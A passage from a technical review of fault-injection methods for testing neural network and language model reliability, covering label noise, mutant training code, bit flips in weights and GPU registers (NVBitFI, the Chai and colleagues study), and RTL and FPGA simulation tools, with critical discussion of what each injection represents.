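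Newer injectors are designed to choose better which labels to corrupt. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) degrades inputs in controlled ways to generate wrong labels that depend on the individual example.

### Seeded bugs in training code

Software engineers have long checked their tests by planting small bugs in a program and counting how many the tests catch. They call each altered program a mutant. DeepCrime, a tool from 2021, does this for machine learning by changing the training data or the training script, for instance by setting a poor learning rate or stopping training too early. Its designers proposed 35 kinds of change and implemented 24, according to *DeepMetis* (2021). They derived the changes from 793 real faults, according to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024).

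Every such mutant has to be trained from scratch. DeepMutation++ avoids this by editing the weights, neurons or layers of a trained model. In two earlier comparisons, working on trained models was roughly 61 and 150 times more efficient.

*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) tested both kinds of mutant against 86 real bugs. For each bug, the researchers made mutants of the repaired program with both tools and trained every version several times. They then recorded which test inputs the repaired model classified correctly but the buggy or mutant model did not.

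They compared these sets of inputs with two measures. Suppose a mutant fails on 10 inputs, the real bug causes failures on 40, and six inputs are in both sets. The coupling strength is 6/10, or 0.6, because six of the ten inputs that expose the mutant also expose the bug. The intersection over union is 6/44, or 0.14, because the two sets together contain 44 inputs and share only six. (The study uses probabilities in place of yes-or-no outcomes, since training the same program twice gives slightly different models.)

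Mutants made before training were more realistic than those made by changing finished models. They had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 bugs, with ties counted in their favour, and the highest median overlap for 64. Both differences were statistically significant. Overlap was still low, so even a mutant of the right kind usually makes the model fail on different inputs from the real bug. The median overlap was between about 0.15 and 0.25 for mutants made before training, and below 0.20 for those made from finished models.

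One likely reason is that DeepCrime makes a single change at a time, whereas the real faults in public benchmarks can combine several, such as a wrong activation function and a wrong loss function. But real bugs are hard to use directly. Ahmed and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 3% of the machine learning faults reported on GitHub and Stack Overflow were reproducible. Researchers therefore still rely on mutants. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) uses DeepCrime's mutants to test whether language models can find and fix bugs. *TensorMutation* (2026) returns to altering weights, which takes less computation, but learns the alterations.

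Editing a weight is a poor way to simulate a programmer's mistake but a better way to simulate a memory fault, which changes a stored number.

### Weights, activations and attention

*GoldenTransformer* (Howard, 2025) describes an open-source tool that injects faults into transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Howard wrote it at an American high school, with mentors at Villanova University, which is good evidence that the method is accessible. Like LLMFI, the tool works with PyTorch and the Hugging Face library.

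The user chooses a kind of fault and a severity, which may set the probability of a bit flip, the size of added noise or the share of values affected. Weight faults flip bits in the weights or change them randomly. Activation faults add noise, force values into a fixed range or set some to zero. Attention faults disturb the part of a transformer that computes how much each token draws on the others. The tool can add noise to the attention mask, which marks the tokens to ignore, or switch off an attention head, one of several units that do this computation in parallel. The tool copies the original weights before injecting faults so that it can restore them.

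Howard demonstrates the tool with two small experiments. One added random noise to the weights of DistilBERT, a small language model trained here to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each weight in the chosen layer had a 5% or 10% chance of corruption. Howard ran 30 trials per layer, each on the same 50 reviews, and accuracy dropped significantly for all ten layers tested. The 30 trials show how much the result depends on where the noise lands, but 50 reviews are too few to measure accuracy precisely, since each review accounts for two percentage points. It is also unclear what the ten layers are, because the standard DistilBERT has six transformer blocks.

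The other experiment flipped single bits in ten layers of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, and measured how well the model predicted 100 short lines of text. Only one layer showed a significant change. With ten comparisons at 95% confidence, there is about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so that change may be due to chance.

The more serious limitation is that Howard's experiment flipped only mantissa bits, where one flip changes a number by at most half. Flips in the exponent bits do most of the harm, so GPT-2's apparent resilience is weak evidence of how it would respond to real memory faults. Howard presents both experiments as proofs of concept, acknowledges that the random noise is synthetic, and reports no results for attention faults.

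Huang and colleagues compared the parts of the last transformer block and found that the matrix that prepares the inputs to attention was moderately resilient. Whether a component was inside or outside the attention mechanism made little difference to its resilience.

A bit flip injected into a weight in the framework affects every later calculation that uses the weight, but a flip in a chip may affect only some of them. The chip copies weights from main memory into caches and registers, and a flip in one of those copies disappears when the chip replaces that copy. *Emulating the Effects of Radiation-Induced Soft-Errors* describes a more realistic memory test. Its software emulator reproduces, in an image classifier, the rate and patterns of memory errors found in radiation tests of a DRAM chip, the usual kind of main memory.

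### DLAFI and permanent accelerator faults

Permanent faults are harder to represent in a framework because a broken circuit keeps corrupting numbers, and which ones it corrupts depends on how the chip divides up the work. Many AI chips multiply matrices on a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add units that pass values to their neighbours. In a simple design, each unit computes one number in a square tile of the result. A 4 × 4 array needs 16 tiles to produce a 16 × 16 matrix, so one broken unit can spoil 16 of the 256 numbers, always at the same position within a tile. An 8 × 8 array needs four tiles, so one broken unit can spoil only four numbers.

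*DLAFI* (Sadati, Chan and colleagues, 2025) injects faults into the intermediate code that LLVM, a compiler toolkit, generates before producing machine instructions. It also models the scheduler that assigns operations to units in a systolic array, so it corrupts the results that a given broken unit would have handled. The hardware details come from register-transfer-level simulations of systolic arrays, described in the thesis behind the tool, *Reliability analysis of deep learning accelerators via software-level fault injection* (Sadati Seyedmahaleh, 2025).

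DLAFI is about a thousand times faster than injecting faults in a hardware simulation, which makes it fast enough to test object detectors and language models. Sadati and colleagues compared different array sizes and schedulers and found that a fault did less harm in a larger array, as the tile example would suggest. Schedulers that balanced the load could make the network less resilient, perhaps because they leave fewer units idle. Faults in the final layers did more harm than faults elsewhere, and vision models withstood faults better than language models.

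Vacca and Buccellato (2025), in *Hardware-Aware Software-Based Fault Injection Platform for DNN Accelerators*, take a similar approach. They criticize the usual bit flips in weights, biases and layer outputs for being independent of the underlying hardware. DLAFI removes much of this weakness for systolic arrays, but it is less flexible because researchers need a model of the particular array and its scheduler.

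### Number formats and inputs

Researchers can also keep the fault the same and change the model's number format. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is popular in AI, has eight exponent bits, the same as the 32-bit format. Flipping the highest exponent bit is therefore just as destructive in bfloat16, and a random flip is twice as likely to hit it.

*BitFlipScope* (2025), which locates and repairs corrupted weights in language models, tests an 8-bit model on the grounds that a flip causes a larger deviation when each weight has fewer bits. That is true of a typical flip. In an 8-bit integer, the average flip moves a weight by 32 steps, a quarter of the largest possible value, while 18 of the 32 possible flips change a 32-bit floating-point weight of 0.2 by less than 1%. But the worst flip causes a larger deviation in the floating-point weight, because it can make the value astronomically large,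 which cannot happen with an 8-bit integer.

A bounded error can still ruin a model's accuracy if it occurs in a critical place. *SBFA* (2025) reduced several language models to close to zero accuracy by flipping a single deliberately chosen bit, in both bfloat16 and 8-bit integer formats.

Experiments that inject one flip per trial also miss an advantage of small formats. An 8-bit model takes up a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit one, so at the same error rate per bit it has a quarter as many flips.

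Inputs are just as easy to alter. A program can add noise to a camera image or change the words in a prompt, and the model receives the same data as if it had come from the sensor or the user. Most such work on language models studies deliberate attacks, so Howard distinguishes it from fault injection. A hardware fault would change a prompt differently because software stores each token as a number. Flipping one bit of token 5,000 could turn it into token 904, probably an unrelated word fragment. Flipping a higher bit could produce 37,768, and if the model's vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens, the program would normally stop with an error. An injector that replaces words with synonyms doesn't reproduce either effect.

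### What each injection stands for

| What the software changes | Real event | What the injection leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels and examples | Annotation mistakes, lost or duplicated records | Which examples go wrong, and which errors occur together |
| Training code and settings | Programmers' mistakes | Combinations of several mistakes |
| Stored weight | Memory error | Error-correcting codes, errors in several bits, and how long the wrong value stays in memory |
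| Activation | Brief fault in an arithmetic circuit | The shape of the corrupted region, and faults in the chip's control logic |
| Attention mask or head | Memory error in the mask; no obvious event that silences exactly one head | How a circuit fault would spread through the attention calculation |
| Results of one array unit (DLAFI) | Permanent defect in that unit | Defects elsewhere on the chip |
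| Number format | The same memory error in a model stored differently | The change in how much memory is exposed |
| Sensor or prompt input | Faulty sensor, or corrupted data on its way to the model | The error patterns of the actual sensor or connection, and any checks that reject bad data |

### When an unrealistic fault is still informative

Software lets researchers choose the site, bit and number of faults, so they can change one thing at a time. A particle beam cannot be aimed precisely enough to do this. When Huang and colleagues compared transformer blocks, they changed only the block and kept the component, the position within it and the bit the same.

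Because software can change any value, a study can inject faults that no hardware produces. For example, corrupting 5% of a single 768 × 768 weight matrix, a common size in DistilBERT, changes about 29,500 numbers at once, each by a random amount, which a particle strike would not do. Software injection can still miss real failures. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) finds a gap between the failures that occur in AI infrastructure and the faults that existing tools can inject.

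The usual defence is that a sensitivity or worst-case study doesn't need realistic frequencies. It helps to write a system's failure rate as a sum over all possible faults f:

failure rate = Σ r(f) × v(f)

Here r(f) is how often the hardware produces the fault and v(f) is the probability that the model then fails. A sensitivity study measures v. If v is zero for every fault that the hardware can produce, the failure rate is zero whatever the values of r, and the defence is sound. Including some impossible faults in such a test helps if it makes the test more likely to cover all the possible ones. A failure is harder to interpret, because the hardware may never produce the fault that caused it, in which case r is zero and the failure adds nothing to the sum.

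Huang and colleagues argue for single flips as the smallest disturbance worth studying. Their argument supports a different conclusion, that if single flips harm a model, there is reason to worry about larger faults. It doesn't show that a model that survives single flips will also survive larger faults.

Problems arise when a study uses deliberately chosen faults to support claims about random ones. *BitFlipScope* describes its test conditions as realistic hardware faults, but its bit flips are adversarial. Its 8-bit model has roughly 25 billion bits, so a random flip has about a 1 in 25 billion chance of hitting any particular one. Locating the damage from a carefully chosen flip is a reasonable test of a defence against attackers, but it is weaker evidence about random faults, which may leave much fainter traces.

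Many studies inject faults to compare two designs, and the comparison is often valid even if the frequencies of the fault types are unrealistic. If design A fails less often than design B under every type of fault, A is better for any mixture of them. Otherwise, the better design depends on the mixture. Suppose A fails after 1% of single bit flips and 40% of faults that corrupt a whole block of numbers, while B fails after 2% and 20%. A is better if fewer than one fault in 21 corrupts a block. Above that, B is better, but an experiment with only single bit flips would wrongly favor A.

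Artificial and human errors can also lead to different results when the faults are wrong labels. Wei and colleagues tested Co-teaching+, a method in which two networks select examples that seem to have correct labels. When people had mislabeled 40% of the examples, it beat standard training by 83.3% to 77.7%. With artificial errors at the same rate, standard training came out slightly ahead, by 86.7% to 85.9%, so a researcher who had only the artificial labels would have had no reason to adopt Co-teaching+. Chan and colleagues ranked five protections using randomly placed label errors. Ensembles, in which several networks vote, came first, and label smoothing, which makes the training labels less absolute, came second. Errors made by people could produce a different ranking.

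## Corrupting instructions on a running GPU

PyTorch runs each layer by launching one or more kernels, small programs that thousands of GPU threads execute in parallel. A hook can change a layer's inputs or outputs, but it can't access what happens inside the kernels. Instruction-level injection changes a value inside a kernel as it runs on a real chip.

NVBitFI, introduced by Tsai, Hari and colleagues at NVIDIA (2021), is a widely used tool for corrupting instructions on a running GPU. It adds its own code to a program's SASS, the machine instructions of NVIDIA GPUs, while the program runs. It doesn't need the source code, so it also works on precompiled libraries, such as those that multiply matrices for PyTorch.

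### How NVBitFI works

The documentation from NVlabs, NVIDIA's public repository for research code, describes a campaign with these steps:

1. The researcher runs the program without faults and saves its output as the golden run. The output has to be the same every time, so the researcher leaves out things like running times.
2. A profiling run counts how often each type of instruction executes in each kernel launch. This is slow because the tool adds counting code to every instruction. A shortcut profiles only the first launch of each kernel and assumes that later launches are the same.
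3. A script picks one executed instruction at random, either from the whole program or from a group such as memory loads. An instruction inside a loop counts once for every time it runs.
4. The program runs again, with extra code only in the chosen kernel launch. Just after the chosen instruction executes, this code alters the register that holds its result, in one thread. It can flip one bit, flip two neighbouring bits, write a random value or write zero.
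5. The tool compares the output with the golden run and records the outcome. A time limit catches programs that hang.

The altered register stands for a mistake in a calculation or a flipped bit in the register itself.

### What hooks miss inside a kernel

Registers hold much more than weights and activations. Before a thread can load a weight, it has to calculate the weight's address, usually with several integer instructions. It also keeps loop counters and partial sums in registers. Fused kernels, which combine several operations into one to save time, keep the intermediate results in registers and return only the final result to PyTorch.

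Jia, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *TensorDynamic*, measured how much difference it makes to inject faults into the partial sums. Their tool alters the results of instructions in Tensor Cores, the GPU circuits that multiply small blocks of matrices and add the products to a running total. A hook can alter the total only once it is complete. On four vision networks, faults injected through hooks usually lowered accuracy more than the same number of equally severe Tensor Core faults. One hook experiment multiplied 500 numbers by 1,000. To lower accuracy by a similar amount, Tensor Core injection typically needed 20 to 200 times as many faults, often with larger errors. Layers and kernels were matched only approximately, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

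### Six language models on an A100

Chai and colleagues used a modified NVBitFI to test language models from three families: GPT-2 (124 and 774 million parameters), Qwen3 (0.6 and 1.7 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1.2 and 3.2 billion). All the experiments ran on a server with one NVIDIA A100. The modified tool can inject several faults in one run and restrict them to one type of instruction or one bit position. Its published algorithm picks a register that an instruction reads, whereas the original tool alters the register that the instruction writes.

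| Experiment | Faults per run | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of abnormal outcomes | 1 to 8, at random | 4,000 per model |
| Causes of crashes | 1, at random | 3,000 per model |
| Causes of SDCs | 1, at random | 3,000 per model |
| Instruction types | 1, in a fixed type | 500 per type |
| Bit positions | 1, at a fixed bit | 500 per bit |
| Components of the model | 1, at random | 5,000 per model |
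| Layers | 1, at random | 5,000 per model |
| Tasks | 1 to 8, at random | 4,000 per model |

With one fault, an average of 21.7% of runs ended in an SDC or a DUE. With eight faults, 85.6% did. This is almost exactly what one would expect if the faults acted independently. If each fault has a 21.7% chance of causing an abnormal outcome, the chance that at least one of eight does so is

1 − (1 − 0.217)^8 = 0.859

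so there is no sign that several faults together are worse than the sum of their separate risks. DUEs rose much faster than SDCs as the number of faults grew. Chai and colleagues suggest that a crash often stops the program before another fault can produce a wrong answer.

### Why most of the damage is crashes

To find out why runs failed, Chai and colleagues read the GPU's error codes in the system log and the messages from CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. Over 90% of the DUEs had one of five causes:

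- an address outside the permitted range
- an address that the memory management unit, which converts a program's addresses into physical locations, could not convert
- a misaligned address, such as an odd address for a two-byte number
- a register number outside the permitted range
- an illegal operand, meaning an input that the instruction cannot accept

The rest included overheating and cases where the cause was unclear from the logs. GPT-2 produced more out-of-range addresses, while Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 produced more out-of-range registers. Chai and colleagues attribute the register errors to fused kernels that use registers heavily. This explains the errors only partly, because an instruction's registers are normally specified in its own code, and the injector doesn't alter that code.

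SDCs were much rarer than DUEs. Chai and colleagues examined 200 SDCs from the runs with a single random fault. If those were all the SDCs across the six models, they occurred in 1.1% of 18,000 runs, and DUEs made up about 95% of abnormal outcomes. Injecting faults through hooks would cause few of these crashes, because a wrong number in a tensor rarely stops a program.

Of the 200 SDCs, 89% came from wrong numbers. In one example, the GPU was calculating a reciprocal by refining a rough estimate when the injected fault flipped bit 30 of the estimate, changing it from 0.2 to 6.8 × 10^37, the same jump as in the earlier example of a corrupted weight. The kernel then multiplied another number by the result, and the error spread. A hook cannot change that reciprocal, but it can write an equally large number into the layer's output, so it can imitate this kind of fault fairly well.

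The other 11% came from wrong addresses. In Chai and colleagues' example, a fault corrupted a register used to calculate where to store a result. The thread then stored the correct number in the wrong place, overwriting what was there, and the intended location kept its old contents.

A hook that only alters tensor values doesn't reproduce this kind of fault. A researcher could write code that moves a number to another place in the same tensor, but would have to know where real faults send it. The wrong address might also belong to another tensor, such as a weight matrix or the KV cache. If the address is illegal, a real fault crashes the program, while the hook lets it continue. With only 200 cases, the share of SDCs caused by wrong addresses could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 15%.

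### Bit 30, and the bit nobody tested

A flip in bit 30 caused silent data corruption (SDC) in 23.4% of runs for GPT-2 and 24.2% for Llama 3.2. The rate was below 1% for bits 0 to 12 and at most 1.15% for bits 16 to 28. When a 32-bit GPU register holds a 32-bit floating-point number, bit 30 is the highest exponent bit, and flipping it makes most small numbers enormous. Flipping bit 31 changes only the sign, and later operations often mask that change. Since a random flip hits bit 30 one time in 32, flips there alone would give these models an SDC rate of about 0.75%.

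Crashes depended much less on which bit was flipped. The average DUE rate was about 17% for bits 0 to 12 and somewhat higher for the upper bits. Integers have no exponent, and flipping almost any bit of an address makes it point somewhere else. Bit 0 had an unusually high average DUE rate for a low bit, 26.4%, possibly because flipping it makes an even address odd. The GPU rejects odd addresses as misaligned when it loads or stores a number of two bytes or more.

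To save time, Chai and colleagues tested only every fourth bit from 0 to 28, plus bits 30 and 31. They skipped bit 14, which may matter a great deal. A register can also hold two 16-bit numbers, one in each half, whose highest exponent bits are bits 14 and 30. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* flipped bits in registers packed this way and got "not a number" values from both positions. The machine code that Chai and colleagues print also handles 16-bit numbers, so their models could have a second peak at bit 14.

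### Estimating vulnerability from the instruction mix

Chai and colleagues also tried to predict how vulnerable a model is from the instructions it executes. They first measured how often a fault in each type of instruction leads to an SDC or a DUE. Floating-point additions and Tensor Core instructions were fairly resilient. Shifts, bitwise logic and an instruction that calculates addresses were much more vulnerable, but they make up a small part of the work. Then they took a weighted average:

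V = Σ p(i) × v(i)

Here p(i) is the share of executed instructions of type i, and v(i) is the probability that a fault in one of them causes an abnormal outcome. For example, suppose v(i) is 10% for 70% of the instructions, 30% for another 25%, and 60% for the remaining 5%. Then V is 0.07 + 0.075 + 0.03, or 17.5%. For types they had not measured, Chai and colleagues used the average of similar types.

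The estimate had a relative error of 29.3% for Qwen3-1.7B and less than 24% for the other models, including less than 7% for GPT-2. The method tended to overestimate, but it correctly showed that the larger model in each family was less vulnerable than the smaller one. It is therefore useful for choosing which models to test more thoroughly, but too rough to distinguish between two models with similar vulnerability.

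Chai and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to dependencies between instructions. But the formula doesn't require instructions to be independent when each run has only one fault. It follows from the law of total probability and is exact as long as the injector samples instructions in proportion to p and every v is correct. The rough values used for unmeasured types are one likely source of error. The sampling is another, because the published algorithm picks a kernel launch first and then an instruction within it. If every launch is equally likely to be picked, instructions in short kernels receive a disproportionate number of faults.

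### One input per task

The comparison of tasks is the weakest part of the work because it uses only one input from each dataset. Chai and colleagues used six datasets, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems), PIQA (questions about everyday physical situations) and XSum (news summaries). They chose one question that the model answered correctly without faults from each of the four datasets scored by accuracy, and one passage of text from each of the other two. Processing the one XSum passage took trillions of instructions, so testing whole datasets would have taken far too long.

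Thousands of runs therefore give a precise estimate for one input but little information about the task. Some models still answered the GSM8K question correctly about 60% of the time after eight faults, while GPT-2's rate on the WikiText-2 passage fell from 68.6% with one fault to below 10% with eight. Chai and colleagues conclude that reasoning tasks are less sensitive than long-text generation. But GPT-2 solves only about 1% of GSM8K problems, so the question used to test it was not typical. A longer question, or one with a less obvious answer, might have reversed the result.

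The evidence about model size is mixed for the same reason. In each family, the larger model was less vulnerable overall than the smaller one, but it was more reliable in only seven of 18 comparisons on individual tasks.

The results for components are based on more data. Chai and colleagues compared each component's output with the golden run and counted how often a wrong output led to a wrong answer. The final layer, which turns activations into a score for each token, was the most vulnerable in every model, reaching over 18% in Qwen3-0.6B. Normalization layers, which rescale activations to a standard range, were generally below 2%. Single transformer blocks are harder to judge. The first block of the larger Llama model had an error rate close to 30%, but the 5,000 runs were spread over 28 blocks, so each block had fewer than 180, and the error rate includes only runs that changed the block's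 output.

### What stays out of reach

NVBitFI can alter only values in registers. Yang and colleagues point out that it cannot change the instruction itself, for example by turning an addition into a subtraction or making it read a different register. It also cannot reproduce a fault in a cache line (a small block of cached data) that the GPU writes back to memory without reading again. If that line is part of the program's output, the output is wrong even though every instruction worked correctly.

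The original NVBitFI also limits when a fault can occur. It corrupts a register just after an instruction writes it, so every later instruction that reads the register gets the wrong value. However, a particle can also strike between two reads. In a ten-instruction example from Yang and colleagues, one instruction reads the correct value from a register before the flip, and three read the register afterwards.

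Schedulers, buffers and pipeline registers (which hold data between the stages of a circuit) are invisible to the program, so NVBitFI cannot inject faults into them directly. It can imitate the effects of such faults only if researchers already know them. In *Understanding the Effects of Permanent Faults in GPU's Parallelism Management* (2023), Guerrero-Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues studied the circuits that fetch, decode and schedule instructions. A defect there can change an instruction, switch threads on or off, or assign the wrong hardware resource, and it may affect many threads at once. No suitable software fault model existed, so they first simulated the circuits gate by gate and sorted the resulting errors into 13 types. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) modified NVBitFI to corrupt a whole warp, a group of threads that execute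 the same instruction together.

These gaps can change which program looks safer. Yang and colleagues tested 11 general-purpose programs with NVBitFI and with a simulator that flips bits in registers, caches and shared memory. The two methods gave opposite vulnerability rankings for 23 of the 55 possible pairs of programs. The simulator includes faults in idle storage, which do no harm, so a program that uses little of the chip appears less vulnerable. Yang and colleagues treat the simulator's results as correct, though it is an unofficial model of the NVIDIA GPU. The simulator took 1,258 machine-days, compared with 10 for NVBitFI.

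### Access, cost and the tie to NVIDIA

NVBitFI is free to download, and anyone with a suitable NVIDIA GPU can use it. The NVlabs documentation includes instructions for the Jetson Nano, a small computer for hobbyists and robots. *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs* (2022) lists five GPU generations that NVBitFI supports, up to Ampere, which includes the A100. The underlying library, NVBit, also has to be updated for new chips. According to NVlabs' release notes, version 1.8, from April 2026, added support for newer memory instructions on the Hopper and Blackwell generations, with some limitations.

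The tool takes more effort to use than a hook because a researcher who wants to hit a particular layer has to work out which kernel launch belongs to it. In an example from Jia and colleagues with 50 launches per batch, the fourth layer of batch 2 corresponds to launch 2 × 50 + 4 = 104. A change in batch size or a newly fused kernel makes that number wrong. The framework may also choose different kernels in the profiling and injection runs, so that the fault hits the wrong instruction.

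Computing time is the larger obstacle. Chai and colleagues used about 1,750 GPU-hours, or 73 days on one A100, to study vulnerability factors, instruction types, bits, components, layers and tasks. Their experiments on abnormal outcomes and their causes took additional time. Huang and colleagues used 3,000 A100 hours for LLMFI, but they could run whole sets of questions. The models that Chai and colleagues tested are also small by 2026 standards, and their mixed results on model size give little basis for predicting the behavior of much larger models.

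SASS exists only on NVIDIA GPUs, so NVBitFI cannot test chips from other companies. In *BitIR*, Dunlavy, Papka and Lan (2026) avoid this limitation by injecting faults into LLVM's intermediate code, before the compiler produces instructions for a particular GPU. They injected about 141,000 single-bit faults into eight small programs, only one of them from machine learning, and tested each fault on NVIDIA, Intel and AMD GPUs. Only 10.4% of the faults had the same outcome on all three.

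The effects of address faults varied especially widely between GPUs. In a program that rotates a matrix, 79.1% of these faults ended in failure on the NVIDIA GPU, while about 94% on the Intel GPU and 95% on the AMD GPU silently corrupted the output. Part of the difference may come from the compilers and other software, since Dunlavy and colleagues didn't separate their effects from those of the chips. The combined effect is what matters to someone running a model, so crash rates from an A100 may not apply to another company's GPU. If language models behave like the matrix program, many of the address faults that caused crashes on the A100 would produce wrong answers without warning on the Intel and AMD GPUs.

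## Simulating the chip: what accuracy costs in time and access

In a simulated chip, the schedulers, buffers and pipeline registers that NVBitFI cannot reach are ordinary variables, so a researcher can flip any of their bits in any clock cycle and trace the resulting error. But simulation is slow, because a general-purpose processor has to work through circuits that a real chip updates all at once.

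### Three levels of detail

A microarchitecture simulator models storage and timing, but not every circuit. When the simulated chip multiplies two numbers, the host computer does the multiplication and the simulator delivers the answer when the real chip would. Because the model has no multiplier circuit, a researcher cannot inject a fault into one.

An RTL simulator works from the chip's design files. It computes the next value of every register in every cycle, including registers that hold nothing useful at the time. It includes the control signals and pipeline registers that a microarchitecture model leaves out or simplifies. Multiplication is usually still a single operation in the design files.

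Gate-level simulation replaces that operation with the network of gates the factory would build. A simple circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has about 300 gates, and the simulator has to compute each gate's output. In return, the researcher can break a single wire inside the multiplier and see which products come out wrong.

On the blog Computer Architecture Today, Dimitris Gizopoulos of the University of Athens gives approximate speeds for each level. The last column below applies them to a program that runs for 10 seconds on a chip executing 3 billion instructions per second.

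| Level | Instructions per second | Time for the 10-second program |
|---|---|---|
| Real chip | 1 to 3 billion | 10 seconds |
| RTL design running on FPGAs | 5 to 10 million | 50 to 100 minutes |
| Microarchitecture simulation | 0.3 to 1 million | 8 to 28 hours |
| RTL simulation | 10,000 to 50,000 | 1 to 5 weeks |
| Gate-level simulation | Under 1,000 | About a year or more |

### Why nobody tests every fault

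These times are for one run, and a campaign needs thousands. *Thales* (Tyagi, Gan and colleagues, 2022) tested a bit flip in every flip-flop (a circuit that stores one bit) at every clock cycle for one 7 × 7 convolution layer on a simulated systolic array. This took 2.6 billion injections and 216,000 processor-hours, or about 25 years on a single processor. For whole networks, it had to test only a sample of the possible flips.

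Exhaustive testing is just as impractical for a network in use. The trigger at Belle II, a particle physics experiment in Japan, has 4.4 microseconds to decide which collisions to record. Part of the trigger is a graph neural network, which processes points and the links between them. It runs on an FPGA near the detector, where radiation can flip bits. The design has 211,245 signals. Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues (2026) estimated in *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* that covering them all with one fault per run would take about 488 days, even with many simulations in parallel. That allows about 200 seconds per signal, which is far too little to try every clock cycle.

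The experiments injected many faults in each run, one every 1,846 nanoseconds on average, which is how long data takes to pass through the design. Runs on the full design received an average of 56 faults, and only 0.02% of them finished without a failure. Real radiation causes faults several orders of magnitude less often, so the results show which parts of the design are weaker than others but don't provide a failure rate for the detector.

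Even the comparison between parts depended on how the researchers distributed the faults. The smallest of the four parts survived 53% of its runs when it received faults in proportion to its size, but only 0.03% when it received as many per second as the full design. Fewer particles strike a small circuit, so the first figure is the better guide to what needs protection, but it doesn't show that the circuit tolerates faults well.

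The study counted hangs, timeouts and unreadable output, but did not measure whether the network's answers got worse. Seeing inside the design made a large difference for hangs. When Sotiropoulos and colleagues checked for activity between the stages as well as at the output, their estimate of the average time to failure in one test fell from 142 microseconds to 30, because stalled stages took a long time to affect the output.

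The usual solution is to simulate a random sample of the possible faults. A margin of error of one percentage point requires 9,604 single-fault runs, which would have taken about 22 days at 200 seconds each. That is feasible for one design, but slow for comparing several networks or testing each part separately.

### Running the design on an FPGA

A researcher can also avoid simulation by loading the chip design into an FPGA, whose circuits then operate in parallel like those of the finished chip. In *Late Breaking Result*, Masar, Mrazek and Sekanina (2025) did this with NVDLA, an AI accelerator whose design NVIDIA has published. They added circuits that can replace the output of any of the accelerator's 64 multipliers with a fixed value. The simplest version of these circuits added 18 of the FPGA's small logic blocks to the roughly 94,000 used by the accelerator.

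The FPGA classified 217 images per second with ResNet-18, slightly faster than four threads of a desktop processor running the same network. Testing faults in real multiplier circuits therefore took no longer than an ordinary software run. Accuracy fell as more multipliers failed. Faults in some multipliers affected accuracy more than faults in others, but there was no clear pattern in which positions mattered most.

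The method is less flexible than simulation. Masar and colleagues could corrupt only multiplier outputs, and adding a new kind of fault requires changing and rebuilding the design. The design must also fit on the FPGA. In *Pre-Silicon Verification of Software Safety Mechanisms*, Nabil, Saied and colleagues report that a small version of NVDLA fills 35% of an FPGA but only 0.12% of a commercial emulator, a large machine built for running unfinished chip designs. They ran the accelerator on the emulator and the rest of the system as a virtual machine. This setup was about 1,000 times faster than RTL simulation. All five researchers work for Siemens, which sells the emulator.

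### ENFOR-SA and the single tile

Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *ENFOR-SA*, saved time by simulating only the part of the calculation that the fault touches. Their tool uses Gemmini, an open-source systolic array, and a trial works like this:

1. PyTorch runs the network normally until it reaches the chosen layer.
2. The tool cuts one tile out of the layer's activations and one out of its weights.
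3. An RTL simulation of the array multiplies the two tiles, and the tool flips one bit in one unit during one clock cycle.
4. The tool puts the result back into the layer's output, and PyTorch runs the remaining layers.

The shortcut works because a transient fault inside the array affects only the tile the array is processing at that moment. A permanent fault would affect tile after tile, so the tool would have to simulate many more.

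Simulating only the array instead of the whole chip saves most of the time. The full Gemmini system also includes a processor core, caches and memory controllers. For the first layer of ResNet50, an image classifier, simulating the full system with an 8 × 8 array took 1 hour and 16 minutes, while simulating the array alone took 5.86 seconds. At those speeds, 9,604 trials would take about 507 days on the full system and about 16 hours on the array alone.

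An actual trial is even faster because it simulates only one tile of the layer. For a standard picture, that layer's output has 12,544 tiles of 8 × 8 numbers, and the simulated array multiplies a pair of tiles in about 0.04 milliseconds. Nearly all the remaining time is spent running the network in PyTorch. Across ten image classifiers and nearly 42 million faults, ENFOR-SA was on average 6% slower than software-only injection, with slowdowns ranging from 1.3% to 14.7%.

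Tonetto and colleagues' injection method also saves time because it leaves the design unchanged. HDFIT, an earlier tool, adds a possible fault to every assignment in the design, 632 of them in an 8 × 8 array, which makes each simulated cycle about three times slower. In a systolic array, each unit copies values from its neighbour, so the newer method flips a bit in the neighbour's register just before the copy. The simulator then overwrites that register with its correct next value, and the error remains only in the intended unit. Given the same faults, the two tools produced identical wrong outputs.

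RTL simulation can also inject faults into control signals, which have no equivalent in PyTorch and so are out of reach for a software injector. Each Gemmini unit has a "valid" bit that makes it process arriving numbers. If a fault clears this bit, the unit misses one step and its sum comes out wrong. Another bit makes the unit take over the running total from the unit above, which should happen only before and after the multiplication. A fault that sets this bit too early corrupts that unit and every unit below it in the column. The top rows of the array are therefore the most critical, and an engineer who can protect only some units would start there.

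### Ten models, two rankings

In Tonetto and colleagues' experiments, these shares of the injected faults were critical, changing the predicted class:

| Model | Software-only injection | RTL injection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% | 2.7 |
| DeiT-T | 9.95% | 0.91% | 10.9 |
| DeiT-S | 9.02% | 0.85% | 10.6 |
| ResNet18 | 1.76% | 0.64% | 2.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% | 1.6 |
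| ShuffleNet | 2.11% | 0.60% | 3.5 |
| ResNet50 | 0.97% | 0.34% | 2.9 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.76% | 0.29% | 2.6 |
| ResNeXt64 | 1.02% | 0.19% | 5.4 |
| ResNeXt32 | 0.60% | 0.11% | 5.5 |
| Mean | 2.98% | 0.55% | 5.4 |

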